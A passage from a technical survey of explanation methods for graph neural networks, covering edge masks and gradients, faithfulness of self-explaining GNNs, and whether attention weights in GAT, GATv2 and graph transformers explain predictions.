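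Both ideas could be useful for graph networks but would need adapting. Anani and colleagues count changes to a set of examples, so on a set of molecules one edit would replace a whole molecule, and the guarantee would not cover deleting one bond. Hadad and colleagues cover small continuous changes, which suits attributes such as temperature or charge. An edge is either present or absent, so a proof about removing edges would have to treat each altered graph as a separate case. A molecule with 20 bonds has more than a million possible combinations of bonds to delete.

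## Finding the nodes and edges a prediction depends on

Researchers who want to understand a graph network usually start by locating the part of the input graph that a prediction depends on. If a network labels a molecule mutagenic because of three atoms, for example, they know to trace the internal values at those atoms. There are usually too many sets of edges to test them all, so most methods score each edge and keep the ones with the highest scores.

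### GNNExplainer

The method that shaped most later work comes from Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*. It leaves the trained network unchanged and looks for a small subgraph $G_S$ that shares as much information as possible with the prediction $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S}\ \mathrm{MI}(Y, G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term doesn't depend on the subgraph, so the task is to find the subgraph on which the network is most certain. Taken literally, certainty about any class would do, including a class the network didn't predict. The version that people run therefore asks for a high probability of the original prediction $\hat y$. It works as follows.

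1. Give every edge an adjustable number and pass it through a sigmoid, which turns it into a weight $\omega_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. These weights are the mask.
2. Multiply the entries of the adjacency matrix $A$ by the mask and run the network on the result, so that an edge with weight 0.3 counts for 30% of a normal edge.
3. Compute the loss
$$-\log P(\hat y \mid A \odot \omega) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{(i,j)} \omega_{ij} \;+\; \frac{\beta}{|E|} \sum_{(i,j)} H(\omega_{ij}),$$
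where $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, $|E|$ is the number of edges and $H(\omega) = -\omega\log\omega - (1-\omega)\log(1-\omega)$.
4. Change the mask by gradient descent to lower the loss, and repeat.
5. Drop the edges with low weights. The remaining edges are the explanation.

The second term penalizes the mask's size, since the mask could otherwise keep edges that don't affect the prediction. The third term penalizes weights between 0 and 1. It is 0.69 for a weight of 0.5, 0.33 for 0.9 and zero for 0 or 1. A second mask can select node attributes in the same way. It replaces a hidden attribute with a value sampled from the data instead of zero, because an important attribute may already be close to zero.

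While GNNExplainer searches for an explanation, it runs the network on graphs with fractional edges, which were absent from the training data. The out-of-distribution problem therefore affects finding an explanation as well as testing it.

Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer mainly on planted motifs. In one dataset they attached 80 five-node "houses" to a random graph of 300 nodes, and the network had to classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house or as outside one. In others they attached six-node rings or three-by-three grids to a tree. They counted an explanation as accurate if it gave high scores to the motif's edges. GNNExplainer beat the alternatives, a plain gradient and the attention weights of a GAT, by 17.1% on average and by 43.0% on the grids. Ying and colleagues set the size of each explanation to the size of the planted motif, which a user with a new dataset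 wouldn't know.

GNNExplainer runs a new optimization for every prediction. PGExplainer (2020) trains one small network that scores an edge from the states of the two nodes it joins. *Graph-level Neural Networks* (2022) describes this approach as collective and inductive, meaning PGExplainer learns from many predictions at once and can then explain new ones without retraining. Gradient methods need no training. They compute how fast the output changes as an edge's weight moves away from 1, usually in one backward pass.

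Later evaluations didn't establish which method is best. Amara and colleagues found that most papers proposing a new method ranked the existing ones inconsistently. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* reviews several more comparisons. In these, plain gradients often outperformed more elaborate methods, GIN was much harder to explain than the GCN that most papers use, and on some datasets the existing methods struggled to beat randomly chosen edges.

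### When a learned mask is a gradient in disguise

The results are mixed partly because a learned mask and a gradient can contain nearly the same information. Suppose a one-layer network predicts whether a node has more red neighbours than blue ones. It adds 1 for each red neighbour, subtracts 1 for each blue one and ignores grey ones. A node with two red neighbours, one blue and one grey gets a score of 1, which a sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.73 for "more red".

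| Neighbour | Gradient | GNNExplainer | GNNExplainer, target class reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Grey | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GNNExplainer removes the blue edge because doing so raises the probability to 0.88, and the grey edge because of the size penalty. Both get a weight of zero, although the blue neighbour counted against the prediction and the grey one had no effect. Reversing the target class recovers the blue edge, and subtracting the last column from the one before it gives back the gradients. The mask also doesn't show how much each neighbour counted, so both red neighbours would still get a weight of 1 if one counted ten times as much as the other.

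*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, by He, Rafiey, Mishne and Wang, proves that for any network with a single linear layer, the subgraph with the highest mutual information consists of exactly the edges with positive gradients. For deeper networks, the paper proves that if an edge's gradient stays positive at every weight from 0 to 1, the best weight for that edge is 1, and if it stays negative, the best weight is 0.

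The experiments compared masks by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two masks are proportional. On a red-and-blue task like the one above, with 2,000 nodes, GNNExplainer's masks had a similarity of 0.998 to a baseline that marks the edges with positive gradients. The subtraction trick's masks had a similarity of 0.974 with the raw gradients. On a harder task, where a four-layer network had to predict each node's distance from the nearest infected node, the similarity to the baseline was 0.85.

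The researchers then trained GCN, GAT and GIN networks with one to five layers on eight real datasets. In node classification, few gradients changed sign as the edge's weight went from 1 to 0, so the theorem's condition mostly held, but in graph classification almost all of them did. The masks still resembled the positive gradients, perhaps because GNNExplainer's penalties push weights to 0 or 1 early. The theory doesn't cover that case, and it treats edges one at a time, so it could miss edges that matter only in combination.

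The gradient for an edge can also differ from the effect of deleting it. In the row of nodes 1–2–3–4 with starting values (1, 0, 0, 0), two layers of the sum rule give node 1 the value 2. If the edge between nodes 1 and 2 has weight $\omega$, the value is $1 + \omega^2$, where $\omega^2$ is the part that crossed the edge and came back. The gradient at $\omega = 1$ is 2, but deleting the edge, which sets $\omega$ to 0, lowers the value by only 1.

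The mismatch disappears if the edge has a separate weight in each layer. The value is then $1 + \omega_1\omega_2$, and the gradient with respect to either weight is 1, the same as the effect of deleting the edge in that layer alone. The paper proves that the layer-wise gradient and deletion effect always agree in linear networks.

Scoring layers separately also allows a prediction to be explained by a route instead of a set of edges. On the infection task, the paper's exact search found the true path from the infected node for 99.1% of the test nodes that had only one such path, compared with 91.1% for an earlier approximate search. A route is about as close to a description of a mechanism as locating the input can provide. It shows where the information went at each layer, but not how the neurons along the way turned it into a distance.

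### Two triangles

All of these methods return one subgraph, or one list of scores, for each prediction. Suppose that a network outputs "yes" exactly when a graph contains a triangle, and that the input has two: nodes 1, 2 and 3 form one, nodes 4, 5 and 6 form the other, and an edge joins nodes 3 and 4. (A plain GNN needs some way to tell the nodes apart to do this, or it can confuse two separate triangles with a six-node ring.)

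As with the molecule that had two nitro groups, either triangle is sufficient on its own, so neither is necessary. Of the 128 possible sets of the graph's seven edges, 30 are sufficient, and the smallest of these are the two triangles. The network's behaviour gives no reason to choose one triangle over the other, so the prediction has no single explanatory subgraph.

The methods handle this differently. Deleting edges one at a time gives all seven edges a score of zero, because the prediction changes only when both triangles are broken. GNNExplainer can select either triangle, depending on the mask's starting values, or keep both if the size penalty is weak. Two runs may therefore give different answers that are both correct. Averaging them gives all six triangle edges a score of 0.5, which looks like uncertainty even though each edge belongs to a triangle that is enough for the prediction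 on its own.

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* makes this precise with an idea from logic. A prime implicant explanation is a subgraph that guarantees the prediction whichever parts of the original graph we add back to it. Removing anything from the subgraph would lose that guarantee. Each triangle is one such explanation, and a complete answer would list both. The paper proves that an explanation has some degree of necessity only if it overlaps with every prime implicant explanation. One edge from each triangle would meet this condition, but those two edges alone don't guarantee the prediction. Complete lists are also intractable to compute in general and can be very long.

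The smallest sufficient subgraph can be the same for two different rules. The paper compares the rule "the graph has at least one edge" with the rule "no node is isolated". On any graph where both give "yes", keeping any single edge is enough for either rule to give "yes" again. The smallest explanations are therefore identical on all these graphs, and no number of examples would reveal which rule the network follows. Prime implicants do distinguish the rules. On a triangle, a prime implicant has one edge for the first rule and two for the second, because if we kept only one edge, adding back the third node would leave that node isolated.

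### What a planted motif can't prove

The standard evaluation checks whether an explanation recovers a motif planted in the graph, but the network may have learned to use something else. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) argued in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* that this makes the evaluation unreliable.

BA-2motifs shows how easily this could happen. Each graph contains either a five-node ring or a house, and the network has to say which. A house is a five-node ring with one extra edge, which cuts off a triangle. If the rest of the graph has no triangles, a network could use the score

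$$s = 2t - 1,$$

where $t$ is 1 if there is a triangle and 0 if not, and predict "house" when $s$ is positive. It would be right every time.

For a house, a faithful explanation of this network is the triangle, which has three of the motif's six edges. For a ring, the score of −1 comes entirely from the constant, so a faithful explanation would contain no edges. Measured against the planted motifs, the first explanation would be half complete and the second would be a total failure. An explainer that always highlighted unusual shapes would score higher, even though it would be wrong about the network.

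Some versions of the dataset allow an even simpler shortcut. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) gave each node an attribute that counts the triangles it belongs to, so a network could recognize a house from a single node.

Faber and colleagues proposed other benchmarks, including the infection task, which is harder to solve with a shortcut. If there is only one shortest path from an infected node, deleting any edge on it changes the right answer. A network that also gets the altered graphs right must therefore respond to each of those edges, which accuracy on the original graphs alone wouldn't show.

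### Networks that output their own explanation

The methods so far explain a trained network from outside. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is a limit to how well this can work. Some GNNs are injective, which means that different neighbourhoods always produce different states. In such a network, any change within reach affects the output at least slightly, so the only strictly faithful explanation is everything within reach (all nodes up to $L$ edges away for a node prediction with $L$ layers, or the entire graph for a graph prediction). That explanation would be the same whatever the network had learned, so it explains nothing. Any smaller explanation can only be approximately faithful.

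Self-explaining networks try to avoid this by building the explanation into the prediction. An extractor $e$ scores the nodes or edges of a graph $G$ and selects a subgraph, and a classifier $g$ makes the prediction from that subgraph:

$$f(G) = g(e(G)).$$

Both parts are GNNs and are trained together. The main designs differ in how they keep the subgraph small. SMGNN adds a penalty proportional to the share of edges kept. GSAT penalizes scores that differ from a fixed prior probability, which limits how much information the subgraph can contain. DIR keeps a fixed fraction of the graph. GISST penalizes large subgraphs and scores that aren't close to 0 or 1, much as GNNExplainer does. Another family of models compares the input with learned prototypes, which are typical examples or parts of examples, and displays the region that matched.

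If a classifier sees only the displayed subgraph, its explanation should be faithful by design. Christiansen and colleagues checked four such models on four datasets, comparing each displayed subgraph with a random one of the same size. The fidelity scores below are based on whether the answer is correct and are averaged over five training runs. BBBP is a set of molecules labelled by whether they can enter the brain, and PIGNN+P and PIGNN+T are prototype models.

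| Model and dataset | Accuracy | $\mathrm{fid}_-$, displayed (lower is better) | $\mathrm{fid}_-$, random | $\mathrm{fid}_+$, displayed (higher is better) | $\mathrm{fid}_+$, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGNN+P, BBBP | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| PIGNN+T, BA-2motifs | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| GISST, BBBP | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| PIGNN+P, BA-2motifs | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

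The results in the first two rows are respectable, but the last row is surprising because the network classified every graph correctly, yet removing the explanation it produced almost never affected the result. Some of the other differences are within the noise (the 0.29 for GISST has a standard deviation of 0.25), and the researchers called their results preliminary.

They also suggested a partial defence of the prototype models. These models compute their predictions from similarities to prototypes, so an explanation that names the prototypes is faithful by construction. The error may arise when the software translates a prototype into particular nodes and edges, because that translation is inexact. This would defend the prototypes as an explanation, but not the subgraph shown to the user.

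### How information gets around the displayed subgraph

Azzolin and colleagues traced the problem to four features of the designs that let the rest of the graph influence the classifier.

- **Soft scores.** Edges with low scores still pass on weakened messages.
- **Pooling over the whole graph.** The final readout may include nodes outside the explanation.
- **Reused states.** The classifier may start from the extractor's node states, which already contain information from each node's neighbourhood, instead of from the original attributes.
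- **Long-range connections.** Some designs add a virtual node that exchanges messages with every other node.

Showing only the edges with high soft scores can misrepresent a prediction. Suppose the prediction for a node depends on the sign of the sum of its incoming messages, each multiplied by its edge's score. One neighbour sends +1 along an edge with score 1, and ten others each send −2 along edges with score 0.1. The total is 1 − 2 = −1, so the prediction is negative. A display of edges with scores above 0.5 would include only the first edge, which counted against the prediction.

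Fixing these problems had mixed results. Limiting the readout to the explanation improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases on the datasets where a small explanation made sense. Forcing scores to be exactly 0 or 1 raised the faithfulness of the model RAGE on BBBP from 33 to 46 out of 100, with no loss of accuracy. But on a planted-motif dataset, the same change cut GSAT's accuracy from 92% to 53% and its faithfulness from 61 to 24, probably because all-or-nothing scores are hard to learn by gradient descent.

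Even if the classifier uses only the displayed subgraph, its prediction can depend on the rest of the graph, because the extractor takes the whole graph as input. A change outside the displayed subgraph can make the extractor choose a different subgraph, which can change the prediction.

### Explanations that only pass on the answer

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, showed that an extractor's explanation can leave out all the nodes that determine the label. In their simplest example, each graph contains red and blue nodes, plus one green node and one violet node. The label is 1 if there are more blue nodes than red and 0 otherwise. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the green node for label 0 or the violet node for label 1, and the classifier can predict the label from the selected node's colour.

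This network is always right, and its classifier uses only the displayed node. But every graph contains both a green node and a violet node, so neither could have determined the label. Instead, the extractor predicts the label and encodes it in the choice of which node to display. The paper proves that this scheme can achieve the best possible loss for five existing designs, including GSAT and SMGNN.

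The usual tests can miss this problem. In a graph with three red nodes and two blue ones, the extractor selects the green node. If we keep only that node, red and blue tie at zero, the extractor selects green on a tie, and the prediction stays the same. Deleting edges doesn't change the counts, so it doesn't change the prediction either. To catch the problem, we have to keep the green node and delete some of the others. If we delete two red nodes, blue outnumbers red, the extractor selects violet, and the prediction flips.

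Azzolin and colleagues proposed the extension sufficiency test (EST), which keeps the explanation, adds back various parts of the original graph, and rejects the explanation if any combination changes the prediction. To check the test, they trained networks to present irrelevant nodes as explanations. On MUTAG, this training lowered GSAT's accuracy only from 80.6% to 79.6%, and GSAT's explanations matched the irrelevant targets almost perfectly. For GSAT on the coloured graphs, a test that kept only the explanation rejected 12% of these irrelevant explanations, and one that randomly deleted edges outside the explanation rejected 11%. EST rejected 49% when it tried 50 combinations per graph, and more when it tried more combinations.

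They then trained networks in the normal way, but tuned them to give small explanations. The digits below are handwritten numerals converted to graphs. The reviews are sentences converted to graphs of words, each with an added comma and full stop.

| Network and dataset | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | What the explanations show |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN, coloured nodes | 98.9% | 87% | Green and violet nodes |
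| SMGNN, digits | 86.8% | 99.5% | Background pixels |
| DIR, reviews | 82.5% | 50% | Punctuation and common words |
| GSAT, digits | 94.7% | 2% | The digit |
| SMGNN, reviews | 83.0% | 4% | Emotional words |
| GSAT, reviews | 84.0% | 0% | The whole sentence |

So the failure occurs without sabotage, but it isn't inevitable. SMGNN gave sensible explanations for reviews and useless ones for digits, and a user couldn't have told this from its accuracy. The last row shows that EST can't detect irrelevant material as long as the relevant material is there too. EST can also reject a good explanation if one of the partial graphs is too unusual for the network to handle. Azzolin and colleagues accept such false alarms in order to catch more bad explanations.

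### The case for self-explaining networks

The best theoretical argument for these networks applies to tasks where the label depends on whether some motif is present, which may include many chemical tasks. For a graph that contains the motif, *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* proves that the smallest sufficient subgraph is also a prime implicant, so it makes sense to train a network to find it. But the proof assumes that the classifier gives the right label for any subgraph, so it doesn't cover the green-and-violet classifier, which has learned a private code.

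Other researchers have tried to fix the explanations. *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* found that networks trained with different random seeds gave inconsistent explanations, and attributed this to size penalties too weak to exclude superfluous edges. Combining several networks' explanations reduced the harm from these edges. Strengthening the penalty instead risks the green-and-violet failure, which appears when the penalty is strong and the explanation shrinks to a single node.

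Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined a related inconsistency in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*. When we feed a network's explanation back into the same network, it often selects different edges. On BA-2motifs, this mostly affected edges outside the planted motif. They propose that the network scores some edges consistently high or low, while the scores of others depend on the surrounding edges and change with them.

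Their repair lowers the scores of unstable edges. If an edge scores $m_1$ on the first pass and $m_2$ on the second, its new score is

$$\tilde m = \max\big(0,\ (1 - \eta\,|m_1 - m_2|)\,m_1\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength. With $\eta = 1$, an edge that drops from 0.8 to 0.3 ends up at 0.4, while one that goes from 0.7 to 0.65 ends up at about 0.67 and overtakes it. The repair needs no retraining and adds about 4–6% to the computing time. It improved the explanations across several designs and datasets, but stability doesn't guarantee faithfulness. In the coloured graphs, an extractor that receives only the green node selects it again, so that explanation is perfectly stable.

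Scientists may find these explanations useful even when their faithfulness is uncertain. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) suggests treating an explanation as a hypothesis about which substructure causes a property, which an expert can test. For example, a chemist could make the molecule without the highlighted group and see whether it still damages DNA. However, that experiment would test the chemistry, and the hypothesis could be right even if the network made its prediction in some other way.

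## Reading attention weights

A network with attention computes a weight for every pair of nodes that exchange information. Researchers can read these weights after a single run, without training a mask or deleting an edge, so the weights seem to offer a ready explanation of the network's output. Whether a large weight shows that one node mattered to another depends on how the network computes the weights and what happens to them afterwards.

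### The fixed ranking in the original GAT

In a GAT layer, each neighbour $j$ of node $i$ gets a score, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights. The score is

$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(a_1 \cdot W h_i + a_2 \cdot W h_j\big),$$

where the matrix $W$ and the vectors $a_1$ and $a_2$ are learned. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by a small constant, here 0.2. The first term inside the brackets, the query term, depends only on the node that the layer is updating. The second depends only on the neighbour.

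*How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2021) showed that this design makes all nodes rank the neighbours they share in the same order. Adding the same query term to every neighbour's term doesn't change their order, and LeakyReLU and softmax both preserve it.

Suppose two nodes have the same three neighbours, X, Y and Z, whose terms are 3, 1 and −2. The two nodes' query terms are 2 and −4.

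| | X (term 3) | Y (term 1) | Z (term −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for query term 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Attention weights | 0.876 | 0.118 | 0.006 |
| Scores for query term −4 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Attention weights | 0.491 | 0.329 | 0.180 |

The second node spreads its attention more evenly, but X still comes first and Z last. The spread can vary only between these two extremes. Any query term of 2 or more makes all three sums non-negative, so softmax cancels the query term and the weights stay at 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. Any query term of −3 or less gives the other, more even set.

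If two papers both cite papers X, Y and Z, and the head ranks X first for one, it will also rank X first for the other, whatever the two are about. A heat map of that head can't show that X is especially relevant to one of them, because the head ranks the cited papers in the same order for every paper that cites them.

The proof applies to each head separately, and averaging several heads can hide the limit. Suppose a second head has the neighbour terms reversed, so that Z gets the largest weight. One node has a query term of 2 in the first head and −4 in the second, and another node has these values swapped. Averaging the two heads gives the first node weights of 0.53, 0.22 and 0.25, and gives the second node 0.25, 0.22 and 0.53. The averaged weights rank the neighbours differently for the two nodes, although each head ranks them the same way for every node.

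Brody and colleagues built a lookup task to show that the limit matters. Each graph has key nodes, which hold a letter and a number, and query nodes, which hold only a letter and are connected to every key node. The network has to give each query node the number that goes with its letter, so each query node has to attend to a different key node. A GAT with one head couldn't fit even the training data. In a graph with ten query nodes, all ten put most of their attention weight on the same key node. A GAT with eight heads fitted the training data but did poorly on new graphs.

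Their repair, GATv2, changes the order of the operations:

$$e_{ij} = a \cdot \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(W\,[h_i \,\|\, h_j]\big),$$

where $\|$ joins the two states end to end. The score no longer splits into a query term and a neighbour term before the nonlinearity. Suppose each state is a single number, and the layer computes $h_i - h_j$ and $h_j - h_i$, applies LeakyReLU to both, and adds the results with a minus sign. The score is then $-0.8\,|h_i - h_j|$, which is highest for the most similar neighbour. With neighbours at 3, 1 and −2, a node at 3 gives scores of 0, −1.6 and −4, while a node at −2 gives −4, −2.4 and 0. The ranking has reversed.

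One GATv2 head solved the lookup task perfectly, even with 100 keys. GATv2 also did better than GAT across a dozen benchmarks, and its accuracy fell less when the researchers added random false edges. Networks without attention did better than both on some benchmarks, including the link-prediction datasets, so attention may not have been necessary there.

Veličković, the lead author of the GAT paper, replied that he had designed GAT for the easily overfitted datasets of 2017, such as Cora, where some nodes may be important to all their neighbours. A fixed ranking of nodes would reduce accuracy only slightly on such data, so a GAT's good accuracy on Cora is not evidence that its attention weights describe relationships between particular papers.

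### Counting an edge each time it is used

In a model with more than one layer, each edge has several attention weights, and researchers have to combine them into one score, usually by averaging them over the layers and heads. The attention baseline that GNNExplainer outperformed used this average. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that averaging makes attention look like a worse explanation than it is, because it ignores where in the computation each weight acts.

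They trained a two-layer GAT on the infection task from the previous section and looked at node 27. Information from node 40, a neighbour, can cross the edge to node 27 in either layer. If it crosses in the second layer, the attention weight is 0.25. If it crosses in the first, the weight is 0.9, but the information then has to stay at node 27 through the second layer, where node 27 gives itself a weight of only 0.25. The edge's total score is

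$$0.25 + 0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.475.$$

Now suppose the edge from node 70 to node 40 has a weight of 0.9 in both layers. Information from node 70 can reach node 27 only by crossing this edge in the first layer and the edge from 40 to 27 in the second, so the score of the edge from 70 to 40 is 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. Averaging would give 0.9 for this edge and 0.575 for the edge from 40 to 27, which reverses their order. The average also includes the second-layer weight of the edge from 70 to 40, which can't affect node 27 because there is no third layer.

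In general, let $A^{(m)}$ be the matrix of attention weights in layer $m$, with row $i$ holding the weights that node $i$ gives to others. For a target node $v$ and a network of $L$ layers, the score of the edge from $j$ to $i$ is

$$\phi_v(j \to i) = \sum_{m=1}^{L} \big[A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(m+1)}\big]_{vi}\; A^{(m)}_{ij}.$$

The product in brackets is the share of node $i$'s state after layer $m$ that reaches the target through the remaining layers. For the last layer, it is the identity matrix. The method, which Shin and colleagues call GAtt, needs no training and has no settings to tune.

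They tested it on seven real datasets by weakening one edge at a time and measuring how far the probability of the predicted class fell. They then correlated these drops with the edge scores. The ranges below cover all seven datasets and networks of two and three layers.

| Edge score | Correlation in GAT | Correlation in GATv2 |
|---|---|---|
| GAtt | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0.03 to 0.27 |
| Averaged attention | 0.05 to 0.37 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
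| Random | −0.08 to 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.04 |

The improvement for GAT is large. Both parts of the correction contributed, though their importance varied. The correlation for a three-layer GAT on PubMed, a citation dataset, fell from 0.85 to 0.42 when the researchers left out the later weights along each path. The correlation for a two-layer GAT on Citeseer, another citation dataset, fell from 0.85 to 0.48 when they averaged over an edge's appearances instead of summing.

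The results for GATv2 are much weaker, which casts some doubt on the paper's conclusion that attention-based GNNs are highly explainable. GAtt was better at predicting whether weakening an edge would change GATv2's predicted class. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.64 and almost 1 for GATv2, compared with 0.87 to almost 1 for GAT.

The test may account for part of the gap. To weaken an edge without deleting it, Shin and colleagues set its score to zero before the softmax. This lowers the edge's weight if the score was positive but raises it if the score was negative. In the second half of the GAT table above, setting Z's score of −1.2 to zero would raise its weight from 0.18 to 0.42. GAT's final LeakyReLU keeps negative scores close to zero, so zeroing them changes the weights less. GATv2 lacks this final step, so its scores can be strongly negative.

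On the infection task, where the correct path is known, GAtt separated the path's edges from the others almost perfectly in GAT. It scored 0.998 on the same scale, compared with 0.879 for averaged attention and 0.927 for GNNExplainer. In GATv2, GAtt scored 0.863 and averaged attention scored 0.472, slightly worse than chance.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers had already debated whether attention weights explain the predictions of text models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights in recurrent networks agreed only weakly with gradients and with the effect of deleting words, and that very different weights could give almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that an explanation can be useful without being the only one possible, and that Jain and Wallace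 had changed the weights separately from the network that computes them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to use different attention, the resulting weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had, and were usually less useful to a simpler model. They also recommended checking whether a network needs attention at all. On one news dataset, forcing equal weights lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960.

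Jain and Wallace found that the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets in recurrent networks, but 0.48 to 0.84 in simpler networks that process each word separately before attention. A recurrent network mixes neighbouring words before attention, so the weight on one word applies to a mixture of words. This matters particularly for graphs because message passing mixes nodes in the same way. After the first layer, the weight on a node applies to all the information that has already reached it.

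### The vectors behind the weights

GAtt follows the attention weights through the layers but leaves out the value vectors they multiply. As the first section explained, a node with a value vector near zero contributes almost nothing, however large its attention weight. A node with a small weight can also contribute more than one with a large weight if its value vector is long enough. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives the example of a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20, which contributes twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

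*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector, $\|w_{ij} v_j\|$, instead of the weight alone. This is easy to compute and accounts for both problems, but it ignores direction. Two neighbours that send long vectors in opposite directions both get high scores, even though their contributions cancel out.

### Attention Graphs

In a graph transformer, a node may attend to any other node, so the attention weights themselves form a graph that researchers can compare with the input graph. El and colleagues built their method, Attention Graphs, on this idea. It has four steps:

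1. Run the network and collect the attention matrix of every head in every layer.
2. Average the heads within each layer.
3. Multiply the layers' matrices. With two layers, the result is $A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$, whose entry for nodes $i$ and $k$ adds up the paths from $k$ to $i$ through every intermediate node.
4. Keep only the entries above a threshold, chosen so that the number of remaining links roughly matches the number of edges in the input graph.

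They compared the four types of model from the first section: fixed-weight attention to neighbours, learned-weight attention to neighbours, distance-biased attention to all nodes, and unrestricted attention to all nodes. Each model had one or two layers, and those with learned weights had one or two heads.

Most edges join two nodes of the same class in only two of the seven datasets, Cora and Citeseer. The other five are Chameleon and Squirrel, whose nodes are Wikipedia articles, and Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin, whose nodes are university web pages.

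The F1 score measures the overlap between the thresholded attention graph and the input graph. If the two have the same number of links, it is the percentage of links they share. The table gives results for models with two layers and two heads. The last column gives the score expected from placing the same number of links at random, calculated from the size of each dataset.

| Dataset | Edges within one class | Accuracy: learned weights on neighbours / distance bias / unrestricted | F1, distance bias | F1, unrestricted | F1, random links |
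|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81% | 87 / 86 / 69% | 37.9% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Citeseer | 74% | 74 / 74 / 69% | 39.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Chameleon | 24% | 61 / 63 / 50% | 34.0% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Squirrel | 22% | 44 / 44 / 36% | 50.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Cornell | 13% | 61 / 62 / 70% | 48.9% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Texas | 11% | 77 / 75 / 77% | 47.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Wisconsin | 20% | 75 / 78 / 81% | 41.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

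Across all model sizes, the F1 scores ranged from 28% to 86% with the distance bias and stayed below 4% with unrestricted attention. El and colleagues concluded that a transformer with unrestricted attention doesn't tend to recover the input graph. The thresholded matrices of models with the distance bias had strong diagonals, which suggested that nodes attended mainly to themselves. Those of unrestricted models had vertical stripes, which meant that a few nodes received high attention from all the others. El and colleagues called these few nodes "reference nodes" and proposed that the model classifies each node by comparing it with them.

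### Whether the model had the edges

The equation for the unrestricted model contains no edges. Each node's update depends on its own state and on the queries, keys and values of all the nodes, which come from the node attributes. The model has no mask, distance bias or positional encoding. Deleting every citation in Cora, or rewiring them all at random, would therefore not change its output.

The low F1 scores therefore show only that training on word counts didn't lead the model to reconstruct the citations. This is a much weaker finding than that the model received the graph and learned to use a different one. Its attention could resemble the citations only if the words in two papers revealed whether one cited the other, and if that also helped with classification. A test of the original claim would need to supply the edges in a form that the model can learn not to use, such as positional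 encodings or edge tokens.

The model's accuracy fits this reading. Without the edges, it reached 69% on Cora, compared with 84–87% for the other models. On the university web pages, it often did best, which El and colleagues took as a sign that long-range interactions matter there. But a model could do well on these datasets by classifying each page from its own words and making little use of attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter's check would help here too. If accuracy stays about the same when all the attention weights are equal, the attention pattern explains little.

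The high F1 scores with the distance bias, such as 86%, may mean only that training didn't override the bias. The bias is one divided by the distance, so a neighbour gets a bonus of 1, a node two edges away gets 0.5, and more distant nodes get less. If the learned part of the attention score were the same for every pair, each node's neighbours would already have larger weights than all other nodes except itself, and much of the graph would be recoverable before training. An untrained model with the same bias would be the natural control.

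The formula is also undefined for a node paired with itself, because it divides one by the distance, which is zero. The programmer therefore has to choose a value, and this choice may affect the diagonals. A large value would produce strong self-attention regardless of what the network learned.

### Attention and distance in molecules

A transformer can discover structure that it isn't given explicitly, as long as the input determines it. In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a standard transformer to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. The model received the atoms' types and coordinates, plus overall properties such as charge, but no bonds or list of neighbours. The coordinates determine the distances between atoms, so the model could infer which atoms were close together.

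The model's attention weights fell with distance, roughly as $1/r^2$ in the early layers and $1/r$ in the later layers. They dropped off at around 6–12 ångströms, which matches the cutoffs chemists usually set by hand when building graphs for GNNs.

Kreiman and colleagues also measured how far each atom's attention reached, defined as the smallest radius containing 90% of its attention. In the early layers, this radius hardly depended on how crowded the atom's surroundings were. In later layers, it was larger for more isolated atoms, which a fixed cutoff can't achieve. Some heads instead attended to a certain number of nearest atoms regardless of distance, and a few attended more to atoms further away.

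The averaged curves could partly reflect the size of the molecules. If attention is spread equally over all atoms, each atom gets a weight of 0.1 in a molecule of ten atoms and 0.01 in a molecule of a hundred. Large distances occur only in large molecules, so average attention would fall with distance even if the weights did not depend on distance.

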